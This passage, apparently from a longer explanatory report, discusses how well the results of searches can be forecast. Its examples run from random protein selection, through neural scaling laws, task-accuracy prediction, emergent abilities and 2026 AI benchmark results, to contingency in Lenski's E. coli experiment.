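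Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one in 10^11 such random proteins works. Starting from that fraction, reaching 6.2% binders in eight rounds requires an average enrichment of about 17-fold per round. Extrapolating that average would have wrongly predicted that one more round would bring the binders to about half the pool. Instead the share stopped rising, and Keefe and Szostak suspected that many of the proteins were folding badly. They had to introduce new mutations and select again, and even then only 34% of the pool bound.

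The frequency is also a rough estimate. One in 10^11 implies the library began with about 60 binders, but only four families emerged, so the screen presumably lost most of them. Brem adds that the early proteins seem to have used their attached RNA to help bind. If so, proteins that bind without it could be rarer.

Brem's summary extends the figure to "any given biological activity", which seems too broad. *Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries* describes a search through a library of about 100 million random genes, which found some that protect bacteria from a virus. If only one random sequence in 10^11 had that ability, a library that size would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any. A frequency measured for one task therefore can't replace a pilot screen for another.

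Chemical tests in 2001 suggested that the best of the ATP-binding proteins, called 18-19, held a zinc atom, but the protein's shape remained unknown until Lo Surdo, Walsh and Sollazzo published a crystal structure in 2004. In their abstract, reproduced on Proteopedia, they call it the first structure of a protein evolved in the laboratory. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* (Smith, Rosenow and colleagues, 2007) describes a fold that biologists had not seen in nature, built around the zinc, although its ATP and zinc binding sites resemble parts of natural proteins.

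### Neural network loss

AI developers forecast loss with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of smaller training runs. A common one for language models is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training. N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because the next word can't always be predicted. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. The developers choose A, B, E and the exponents a and b to fit the runs they have already done.

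Hoffmann and colleagues published one widely used fit in 2022, in the paper that introduced the language model Chinchilla. Their coefficients were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

At this loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct next token is about 14%. Doubling the number of weights would lower the loss by about 0.02, while doubling the training data instead would lower it by about 0.03. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data behind the fit and got different coefficients, which predict a loss of about 1.97 for the same model.

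In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models fell by about 5% with each doubling of the number of weights, over a very wide range of sizes. Their fits implied that most additional computation should go to larger models, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' fits implied that it should be divided about equally between size and data. Developers changed how they trained models as a result of the Hoffmann findings. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work that traced disagreements of this kind to experiments on models that were too small. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computation. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any of GPT-4's partial results.

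*Predict before you train* (2026) tested how far such fits extend, using models trained on a billion jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The researchers fitted a law to runs covering 136 combinations of model size and amount of computation, with up to 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations per run. They then trained five larger models, the largest of which used 113 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

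Percentage errors like these can make a forecast look more accurate than it is when the floor makes up most of the loss. In the Chinchilla example, an error of 1% is about 0.02, as much as the formula predicts the loss would fall if a developer doubled the weights. But the formula also predicts a loss of 2.18 for a model with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the data, so someone who assumed that the larger model would do no better would be wrong by about 13%. An error below 1% therefore shows skill over that range, but it may not be small enough to choose between two similar designs.

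The form of the equation also matters. The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for size and data, so a shortage of data raises the predicted loss by the same amount however large the model is. In *Skaling*, Videau and colleagues (2026) let the two interact. They fitted several laws to runs that used little compute and tested them on 112 that used much more. Their own law had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the additive law's. The additive law did worst, with an error of 3.47%, when the ratio of data to weights was close to the most efficient, and developers would most want to use it there. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) provides some outside support, because the interacting law also extrapolated better to a model with 1.7 billion weights that neither fit had used.

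*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the fitted exponent widens the range of forecasts each time the scale is multiplied. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted loss above the floor will be wrong by about 5% at 100 times the computation and by about 10% at 10,000 times. The floor is also uncertain, and a slightly different floor paired with a different exponent can fit the small runs almost equally well.

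Better fitting can reduce these errors, but it can't help if the developers change how they train. A new data mixture or optimization method can change the curve itself, and then the earlier runs belong to a different search. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local summary of experiments, not a universal theorem. Poorly tuned pilot runs cause a similar problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* finds that, with rigorous tuning, scaling laws hold even for models with a few million weights, but advises care in extrapolating from them.

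### Why a smooth total can hide sudden changes

Loss is an average over very many predictions, so it can fall smoothly even if the model learns each thing abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, that it either has each one or doesn't, and that it learns the most useful first. They also assume that the quanta's frequency of use follows a power law, so the k-th one matters on a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive number.

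Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the examples that need it. Once the network has learned n quanta, the average loss is a plus (b − a) times the share of examples that need a quantum it hasn't learned. That share, summed over the remaining quanta, is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, then n grows in proportion to N, and the loss above a falls as 1/N^α, which is the form of the size term in the scaling law.

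The exponent for data is different. If the network must see a fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it, rare quanta require much more text, and the loss above the floor falls as 1/D^(α/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data. The theory therefore predicts how the exponents for size and data are related, which we could not learn by fitting a curve to size alone.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks. Each subtask asked whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. They set α to 0.4, so the most common subtask supplied about 35% of the examples, the tenth about 1.4% and the hundredth about 0.05%. As the networks grew or saw more data, the loss on each subtask stayed near the level of guessing and then dropped sharply, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.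 Learning the hundredth subtask cuts the loss on that subtask from about 0.69 to nearly zero but lowers the average loss by only about 0.0004, which is too small to notice on a graph.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights. Loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 for the six smaller models, but the largest did not fit this curve. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, as human height depends on many genes. They acknowledge that learning may instead be gradual, and that some of the sudden drops could be noise because they had only one run at each size.

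They then tried to count the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which weights training on them would adjust. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that a graph of group size against rank would have a slope of −1.08, and they measured −1.24. But they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so any slope from about −0.88 to −1.28 would have agreed with the theory, which made the test too weak to distinguish it from many alternatives.

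Other results support parts of the quantization model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law distribution of subtasks, which Michaud and colleagues had to assume, from general assumptions about data. But it also suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. Hoffmann and colleagues' coefficients show the same underestimate. With a = 0.34, the model implies that b should be 0.25, but they found 0.28, and Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives about 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes an alternative in which finishing one skill allows the next to begin. This alternative matches published exponents better in some cases but fails in others.

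A power law alone isn't enough to tell which account is right. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports experiments with neural networks trained on random walks, which are sequences made by stepping at random between linked points. Power laws fitted their losses about as well as they fitted the losses of networks trained on natural language, so such curves can evidently arise without anything like human knowledge in the data. The claim that a smooth total loss can conceal abrupt changes in its parts is better supported, since the 500 subtasks demonstrate it, but how much of a language model's learning is abrupt remains open. Forecasting performance on a particular task therefore requires more information than the loss curve provides.

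### Which variant wins, and how it works

If two herds have the same heritability and a breeder selects equally hard in both, the breeder will predict the same response in each, even if different genes are responsible. A forecast can succeed long before anyone identifies the genes. Hill noted in 2010 that the almost 50 regions of the genome then known to affect human height together explained only about 5% of its genetic variation, although its heritability was around 80%.

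The enrichment calculation for the ATP screen treats all four protein families as binders, so it gives no reason to expect any particular one to outcompete the others. Protein 18-19 came from a single family that Keefe and Szostak improved by mutation and further selection. It differed from that family's typical sequence at 15 of its 80 positions and bound ATP far better than its relatives. Smith and colleagues later selected mutated copies of 18-19 for ATP binding in the presence of a chemical that unfolds proteins. The share that bound rose to about 40% in four rounds, as expected in any working screen. Two changes on the protein's surface came to dominate the pool, though the enrichment rate gave no indication of either, and one of them restored an amino acid that an earlier ancestor had carried.

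The loss formula does not include the random seed or anything inside the network, so it predicts the same loss for every run of the same size on the same amount of data. It therefore could not distinguish Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks that relied on one attention layer from those that relied on two.

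## Going from the score to a named ability

People planning for a new model usually care less about its loss than about whether it will be able to perform a particular task, such as solving school maths problems or breaking into a computer network. Developers usually forecast this in two steps. They use small models first to predict the large model's loss, and then to estimate the task accuracy that corresponds to that loss.

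### Forecasting accuracy in two steps

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this procedure on two language models, one with 7 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion weights trained on 5 trillion. They fitted their formulas to a "ladder" of 16 smaller models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion weights, with four amounts of training text for each size. Training the ladder took about 1% as much computation as training the two large models.

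The tasks were multiple-choice tests. One question describes a woman with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and asks what happens next. The correct answer is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. For each question the researchers calculated a task loss, which is low if the model assigns the text of the correct answer a high probability for its length. They calculated the same loss for the other answers and counted the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice.

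To predict a large model's task loss, they fitted the usual formula for size and data to the ladder's task losses. To convert task loss into accuracy, they fitted an S-shaped curve to about 1,400 measurements taken during the ladder's training:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − M)))

L is the task loss, b is roughly the accuracy of a model that guesses, and a is how far accuracy can rise above b. M is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and its maximum, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises.

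The two steps rest on different assumptions. Extending the loss formula assumes that the training recipe stays the same, as with any scaling law. Converting loss to accuracy assumes that accuracy depends only on the loss, however the model reached it. The conversion also requires some small models that already score above the level of guessing. Without them, nobody can tell where accuracy starts to rise or how steeply.

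An error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy, where it can grow or shrink. It matters most while the model is acquiring the ability. Suppose guessing gives 25%, a perfect model gets 100%, M is 1 and k is 10. If the true loss is 1.00, accuracy is 62.5%, but a forecaster who predicts a loss of 1.05 will predict an accuracy of 53.3%. The 5% error in loss becomes an error of about nine percentage points in accuracy. If the true loss is 1.50, the same 5% error hardly matters, because accuracy is close to 25% either way.

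Bhagia and colleagues predicted the accuracy of both large models to within two points on four of their eight tests. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. When they predicted accuracy from model size and data in a single step, the average error was over 30 points.

For the 7-billion-weight model, the error in predicted accuracy was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the error in predicted loss. On a set of difficult school science questions, the predicted loss was off by 7.0% and the predicted accuracy by 16.9%. On a test of common sense, the predicted loss was off by 11.7% but the predicted accuracy by only 4.2%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the errors from the two steps largely cancelled. The loss forecast was off by 11.4%, and the curve that converts loss to accuracy was off by 4.3% even when the researchers supplied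 the true loss, yet the final accuracy forecast was off by only 1.8%. Each step therefore needs to be checked separately, since an accurate final forecast can hide errors in both.

Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ out of their main eight tasks because its scores were noisy. They also found that tasks on which a small model's loss fluctuated more near the end of training tended to have larger errors in predicted accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82. A forecaster can check for this fluctuation in advance.

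### How often accuracy follows loss

Prediction is less reliable across a less selective set of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, accuracy fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to interpret, or showed no trend.

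The 39% is the share of tasks that fitted a straight line closely after a simple transformation of the loss, in one collection of models. It is not the chance that a given forecast will succeed, because a task with a sudden jump may follow an S-shaped curve that a better method could find. Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques may overcome the problem, as they did for training neural networks, which was once notoriously difficult.

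They also found that the trend on a single task can depend on the experimental setup. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a separate study by Magnusson and colleagues, and three of the ten showed different trends there. Accuracy on the common-sense test rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but followed a clean curve in Magnusson and colleagues' models. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in Magnusson and colleagues' models because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

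Even the text used to measure the loss makes a difference. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in a conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better if the loss was measured on web text, but the C4 models did better if it was measured on computer code.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests. A model's accuracy depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose the right answer's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.40 as models grow, while one wrong answer's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The loss on the right answer has fallen, but the model now gets the question wrong. A forecaster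 would therefore also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

Loss is a better guide to ability when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. This held across different sizes, architectures and training settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* also checked this by comparing two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on several easy tests, and both followed the same trend of accuracy against loss.

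The rule that models with equal loss have equal abilities helps a developer choose between two designs. If one design reaches every level of loss with less compute, it will also reach the abilities that come with each level with less compute, even if the developer doesn't know what those abilities are. But a forecaster usually wants to know what a model will do at a loss that no model has yet reached, and the rule can't predict that. The rule also fails when developers change the data, as they often do between models.

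### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The two-step procedure works least well for abilities that small models seem to lack altogether. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and lists dozens of examples. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers stayed close to zero until the models reached 13 billion weights.

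This can mislead experts. In one test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers thought the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later did better than guessing without the major changes they had suggested.

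Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit unless every part of an answer is right. If each part is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, an answer with n parts is entirely right with probability p^n. For a task with 30 steps:

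| Chance that each step is right | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

The average number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter from the top of the table to the bottom, while the chance of a perfect answer rises from almost zero to about three in four. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would probably score zero on a test of only 100 questions, and a researcher might conclude that it cannot do the task at all.

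Schaeffer and colleagues tested predictions from this account on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept exact-match scoring but generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, came from exact-match or multiple-choice scoring.

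The researchers also produced jumps on purpose. A family of image networks became steadily better at reproducing pictures, as measured by average error. When they counted a picture as a success only if its error fell below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in their own paper. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. They still thought the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a chain of correct steps. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. A model's probability for the right option may climb from 0.20 to 0.45 while its score stays at zero, and the score becomes one only when that option overtakes the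 others. Jumps on these tests disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probabilities instead, at least for the models whose results were public.

Someone who needs a working 30-line program needs all 30 lines to be right, so the jump matters to them even if researchers use a smoother measure. The formula lets a forecaster predict the jump from the accuracy per step, but the forecast of that accuracy has to be very precise. The chance of a perfect answer is 55% at 0.98 per step and 74% at 0.99. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes are not. One misunderstanding can spoil every later step, or a model may correct an earlier mistake.

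Later work has found sudden jumps in ability that a change of metric does not remove, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that such jumps never happen. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models of different sizes trained on the same data. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the general loss fell below a threshold, even when measured with continuous metrics. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, also found breakthroughs under continuous metrics, and traced them to differences between random seeds. The sharp drops in Michaud and colleagues' 500 subtasks were also in the loss itself, which is among the smoothest measures available.

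*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inside of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in the loss on single examples and in a network's internal activity during one training run. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also disputes Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that emergent abilities "evaporate". It points out that part of their count used a very strict cutoff for jumps, which would make them look rarer.

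Other jumps depend on how someone asks the question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models had not gradually improved at adding large numbers as they grew, but they became much better at it once people prompted them to work step by step. Bhagia and colleagues note a similar effect in multiple-choice tests. Models need several billion weights before they can name the letter of the right answer, but much smaller models show measurable progress if researchers compare the probabilities they assign to the full answers.

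The metric dispute therefore seems settled for long exact-match tasks, where Schaeffer and colleagues' formula explains most of the jump, but not for abilities in general. Before treating a score of zero as evidence that a model lacks an ability, a forecaster can rescore the answers with partial credit, add test questions and try other prompts. If small models still score no better than guessing, their results offer little to extrapolate from. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

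### Newer ways to forecast an ability

One way to get information from models that fail a test is to give them help. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models part of a worked solution and measured how accuracy changed with the size of the hint. They then fitted one curve to both the hint and the amount of training computation:

accuracy = lowest score + (highest score − lowest score) × S(c × log of computation + h × hint size + constant)

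S is a standard S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers estimate c, h and the other numbers from small models. The full version also has a floor, so accuracy can stay flat before rising. Because computation and hints add together inside the function, more of one can make up for less of the other. If half a solution helps as much as 1,000 times more computation, a small model's score with half the solution indicates what a model with 1,000 times the computation will score with no hint. Setting the hint size to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

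They tried this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with language models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 arithmetic operations. Without hints, accuracy stayed close to zero up to about 10^22 operations. When the models were given a random half of the words in the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%.

The researchers' most accurate forecast used hints from a stronger model, which had seen the solution and influenced each word of the answer. A law fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 operations predicted the largest model's accuracy of 25.9% to within three points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models without hints missed by 13 points, and by 12 when the researchers included models trained with up to 10^22 operations. Across several model families and tests, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

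The method requires problems with known solutions, so it suits abilities that people can already specify and test. The tests also used existing models. Van Adrichem and colleagues left families in which every model scored zero without hints out of the main comparisons because they considered those predictions trivial. But a forecaster doesn't know beforehand that an ability will fail to appear, so a method for predicting abilities early should also be judged on its false alarms.

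*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) also uses worked solutions, but the model only reads them. At each token, the researchers record how well the model predicted the next one and how certain it was. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps of a written solution. The researchers combine 80 such measurements into a score for each model.

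They tested the score on 18 models from six families and six difficult tests of maths, science, programming and professional knowledge. They used four of the tests to choose how to combine the measurements, then tried to rank the models on the other two, and repeated this for every possible split. The average rank correlation with the models' real performance was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For loss on general web text, the correlation was only 0.36. This illustrates why the equal-perplexity rule has limited use across model families, which learn from different data.

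Patel and colleagues also used the measurements to predict a model's later accuracy from early in its training run, which is harder than ranking models that already exist. Their predictions had about half the error of other methods over an 18-fold increase in computation.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues replaced the fitted curve with a small neural network that forecasts how other networks will improve. They trained it on 144 training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted the remaining accuracies with an average error of 1.99 points. The usual S-shaped curves had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers supplied the true future loss, which left only the step from loss to accuracy to predict.

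On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, a simple baseline that always predicted the average accuracy from the earlier runs had an error of 3.87 points. The S-shaped curves did little better, at 3.57. The neural predictor had an error of 2.11 when given past accuracies but no losses, and 2.02 in its full version. On this test, nearly all the gain came from following the model's own accuracy over time. Developers can therefore use such a method to spot problems partway through a run, but not to decide whether to start one.

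All these forecasts become harder when developers train a model further after it has learned to predict text, for example to follow instructions or reason through maths problems. This stage, called post-training, can change abilities a great deal with little extra computation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore forecast a boundary instead of a single model's score. For each amount of initial training, they estimated the accuracy that only 2% of post-trained models would exceed.

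They fitted the boundary to models from one period, mostly about three months long, and tested it on models from the next. If the forecast is right, about 98% of the new models should fall below the boundary. On four of six tests, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult maths problems the boundary kept rising, so more than the expected 2% of new models scored above the earlier boundary. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the final boundaries were 83% on following instructions and 54% on the maths problems.

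These results suggest that some abilities depend mainly on initial training, while others depend on post-training methods that keep improving. On tests of knowledge, models were already close to the boundary before post-training, but on maths and instruction-following they were well below it. Zhang and colleagues compared the two periods only at amounts of computation that both covered, so they tested whether an old boundary stays valid as methods change, but not whether the curve extends to larger models. Their curve was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points in the next period, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignores computation.

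### Forecasts and outcomes in 2026

The difference between an average and a named ability was clear in 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the rate at about 15. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Extending a straight line through the index would have predicted this rise well.

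The same straight line would have been little help in predicting the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. The foundation reported scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). At its usual rate, the index would have risen by seven or eight points over those six months.

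An S-shaped curve might have given a better prediction once the score had started to rise. The odds of success rose from about 1 in 200 in March to about 3 in 7 in July. If they had kept multiplying at the same rate, the score in early September would have been roughly 60% to 66%, close to the actual score. But this calculation was made after the result was known, from two points and with models from different developers, so it doesn't show that the method can forecast, and in March there was no trend to extrapolate.

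The September result also depended on the harness, the software that presents the puzzles to a model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses for comparisons, and 99.9% on the same day with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. A prediction about ARC-AGI-3 that did not name the harness could therefore have been right or 37 points off, depending on which score someone used to check it.

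Cyber abilities are harder to reduce to a single score. OpenAI assigns its models risk levels, and it first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. Reuters reported on August 7 that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach the next level, "Critical". On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. The August statement gave OpenAI a reason to tighten its controls early, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them. But the statement was not a successful prediction, because it would have been equally true if Astra had stayed below the Critical level. Astra also already existed when OpenAI made the statement, so it is little evidence of how far ahead anyone could have foreseen the ability.

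Expert judgment has not clearly filled the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting competitions. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from recent test results that the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody can check how accurate these dates are yet. The experts' record of predicting test results is only weak evidence that the dates are too late, because a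 model can do better than expected on a test and still be unable to do a whole job.

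## Checking whether a second run would give the same result

Most of the forecasts so far concern a single search, and people usually see only one. If the same search could have ended differently, even someone who knew the selection criterion and the starting point exactly could only give odds on what it would produce, and they would need repeated runs to estimate those odds.

A few repeats are weak evidence that another run would give the same result, even when they agree. If a quarter of all runs end in some unusual way, there is a 42% chance that none of three runs will end that way, and about a 6% chance that none of ten will.

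### Gould and Conway Morris

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) traces much of the argument about repeatability to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In 1989 Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the history of life like a tape and letting it run again. He doubted that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again" because of contingency. In a passage reproduced in *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, he wrote that a historical result depends on everything that came before it, so a major change at any step would have altered the ending. People can explain such a result afterwards by tracing the steps that led to it, but nobody could have predicted those steps.

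Blount and colleagues point out in their 2018 review that Gould described his experiment in two ways. In one version he restarted the tape from identical conditions, which tests whether chance alone can change the outcome. In the other he altered a small detail at the start, which tests how far the outcome depends on history. Biologists have since run both tests on a small scale, the first by letting identical populations evolve side by side and the second by moving populations with different pasts into the same environment. Changing a network's seed does a little of both, since it alters the starting weights and the order of the examples.

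Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, holds that evolution is "remarkably predictable". In *Evolution*, Conway Morris (2010) bases this on convergence, meaning that separate lineages evolve similar traits. He accepts Darwin's mechanism but thinks it leaves life with surprisingly few workable options. Flight, for example, evolved at least twice and perhaps four times among the theropods, the dinosaur group that gave rise to birds. Bacteria and archaea, two separate groups of single-celled organisms, each evolved a rotating motor for swimming. He thinks something like a bird was always likely to evolve, whichever lineage produced it.

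A list of convergences can't show how common convergence is unless someone also counts the traits that evolved only once. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, criticizes Conway Morris's collection of examples for this reason and describes Geerat Vermeij's more systematic 2006 count. Of 78 major innovations, 55 had evolved more than once and 23 apparently only once. The true share of repeats could be higher, because the unique innovations are mostly very old and extinction may have erased other cases, or lower, because Vermeij counted some innovations as independent even though the lineages may have built them from the same inherited genes.

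Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same result. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs in dead wood and dig them out, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its teeth and fingers. This can count as a repeat if the question is whether an animal that digs grubs out of wood would evolve again, but not if the question is whether the same anatomy would.

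### Twelve flasks and one citrate eater

Lenski's long-term experiment is close to Gould's strict version. All twelve populations of *E. coli* descend from one ancestor and live in the same conditions, so they can differ only through chance, mainly in which mutations occur and which survive. Their fitness rose by nearly the same amount, but only one population evolved the ability to live on citrate, after about 15 years.

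The other eleven were leaving a large food source unused. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the medium contains about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose, the sugar the bacteria normally eat. *E. coli* can digest citrate but can't bring it into the cell when oxygen is present. The citrate was left over from a 1950 recipe, in which it helped penicillin kill bacteria, and later laboratories never took it out.

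Blount recounts how the group found the citrate eaters. In January 2003 one flask turned much cloudier than the others, which had always meant contamination, so the group threw the population away and restarted it from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. Tests showed that most of its cells could grow on citrate and carried mutations specific to that population.

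One success in twelve populations suggests a chance of about 8% per population, but with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. The trait may have needed only a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations in this population may have made the trait more likely to evolve. Restarting evolution from older samples could help distinguish these explanations. If the cause was one rare mutation, the starting generation shouldn't matter, but if earlier mutations helped, later samples should succeed more often.

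The group had frozen samples every 500 generations, so it could run this test. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, revived cells from many points in the population's past and let them evolve again. They ran three sets of replays, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*. Citrate use rarely re-evolved, and it did so more often from later samples. Leon and colleagues report that none of the strains from before generation 20,000 evolved it.

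Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 strains taken from the first 15,000 generations. If even one ancestral cell in 2.8 trillion had been a citrate user, the search of the ancestor's cells would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. The population's history therefore changed the odds, although they stayed low even for the later strains.

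By generation 20,000 the population had split into three long-lived branches. Strains from all three could re-evolve citrate use, but strains from the branch where it first evolved succeeded more often. This suggests at least two preparatory steps, one that all three branches shared and one that only the successful branch took.

Leon and colleagues looked for those steps by inserting the decisive mutation, which switches on a citrate transporter when oxygen is present, into strains from different generations. They expected the mutation to become more useful over time. It probably already helped the original ancestor, raising fitness by about 1%, which is close to the smallest difference their method can detect. At generation 31,500, when citrate use took hold, it raised fitness by a little over 2%. In between, however, it was harmful in 11 of the 23 strains they tested, and in five of those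 it cut fitness by more than 20%.

A 1% advantage wasn't enough early on because better mutations were available. Suppose a rival mutation gives an advantage of 10%. In the time the ancestor takes to double 100 times, the citrate user doubles 101 times and the rival 110 times, so the ratio of rivals to citrate users grows by a factor of 2^9, or 512. Leon and colleagues conclude that citrate use could succeed only after the easy improvements had run out, in a lineage without the mutations that made the transporter harmful. Cells then needed a further mutation to make full use of the citrate.

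### Whether the long wait was contingency

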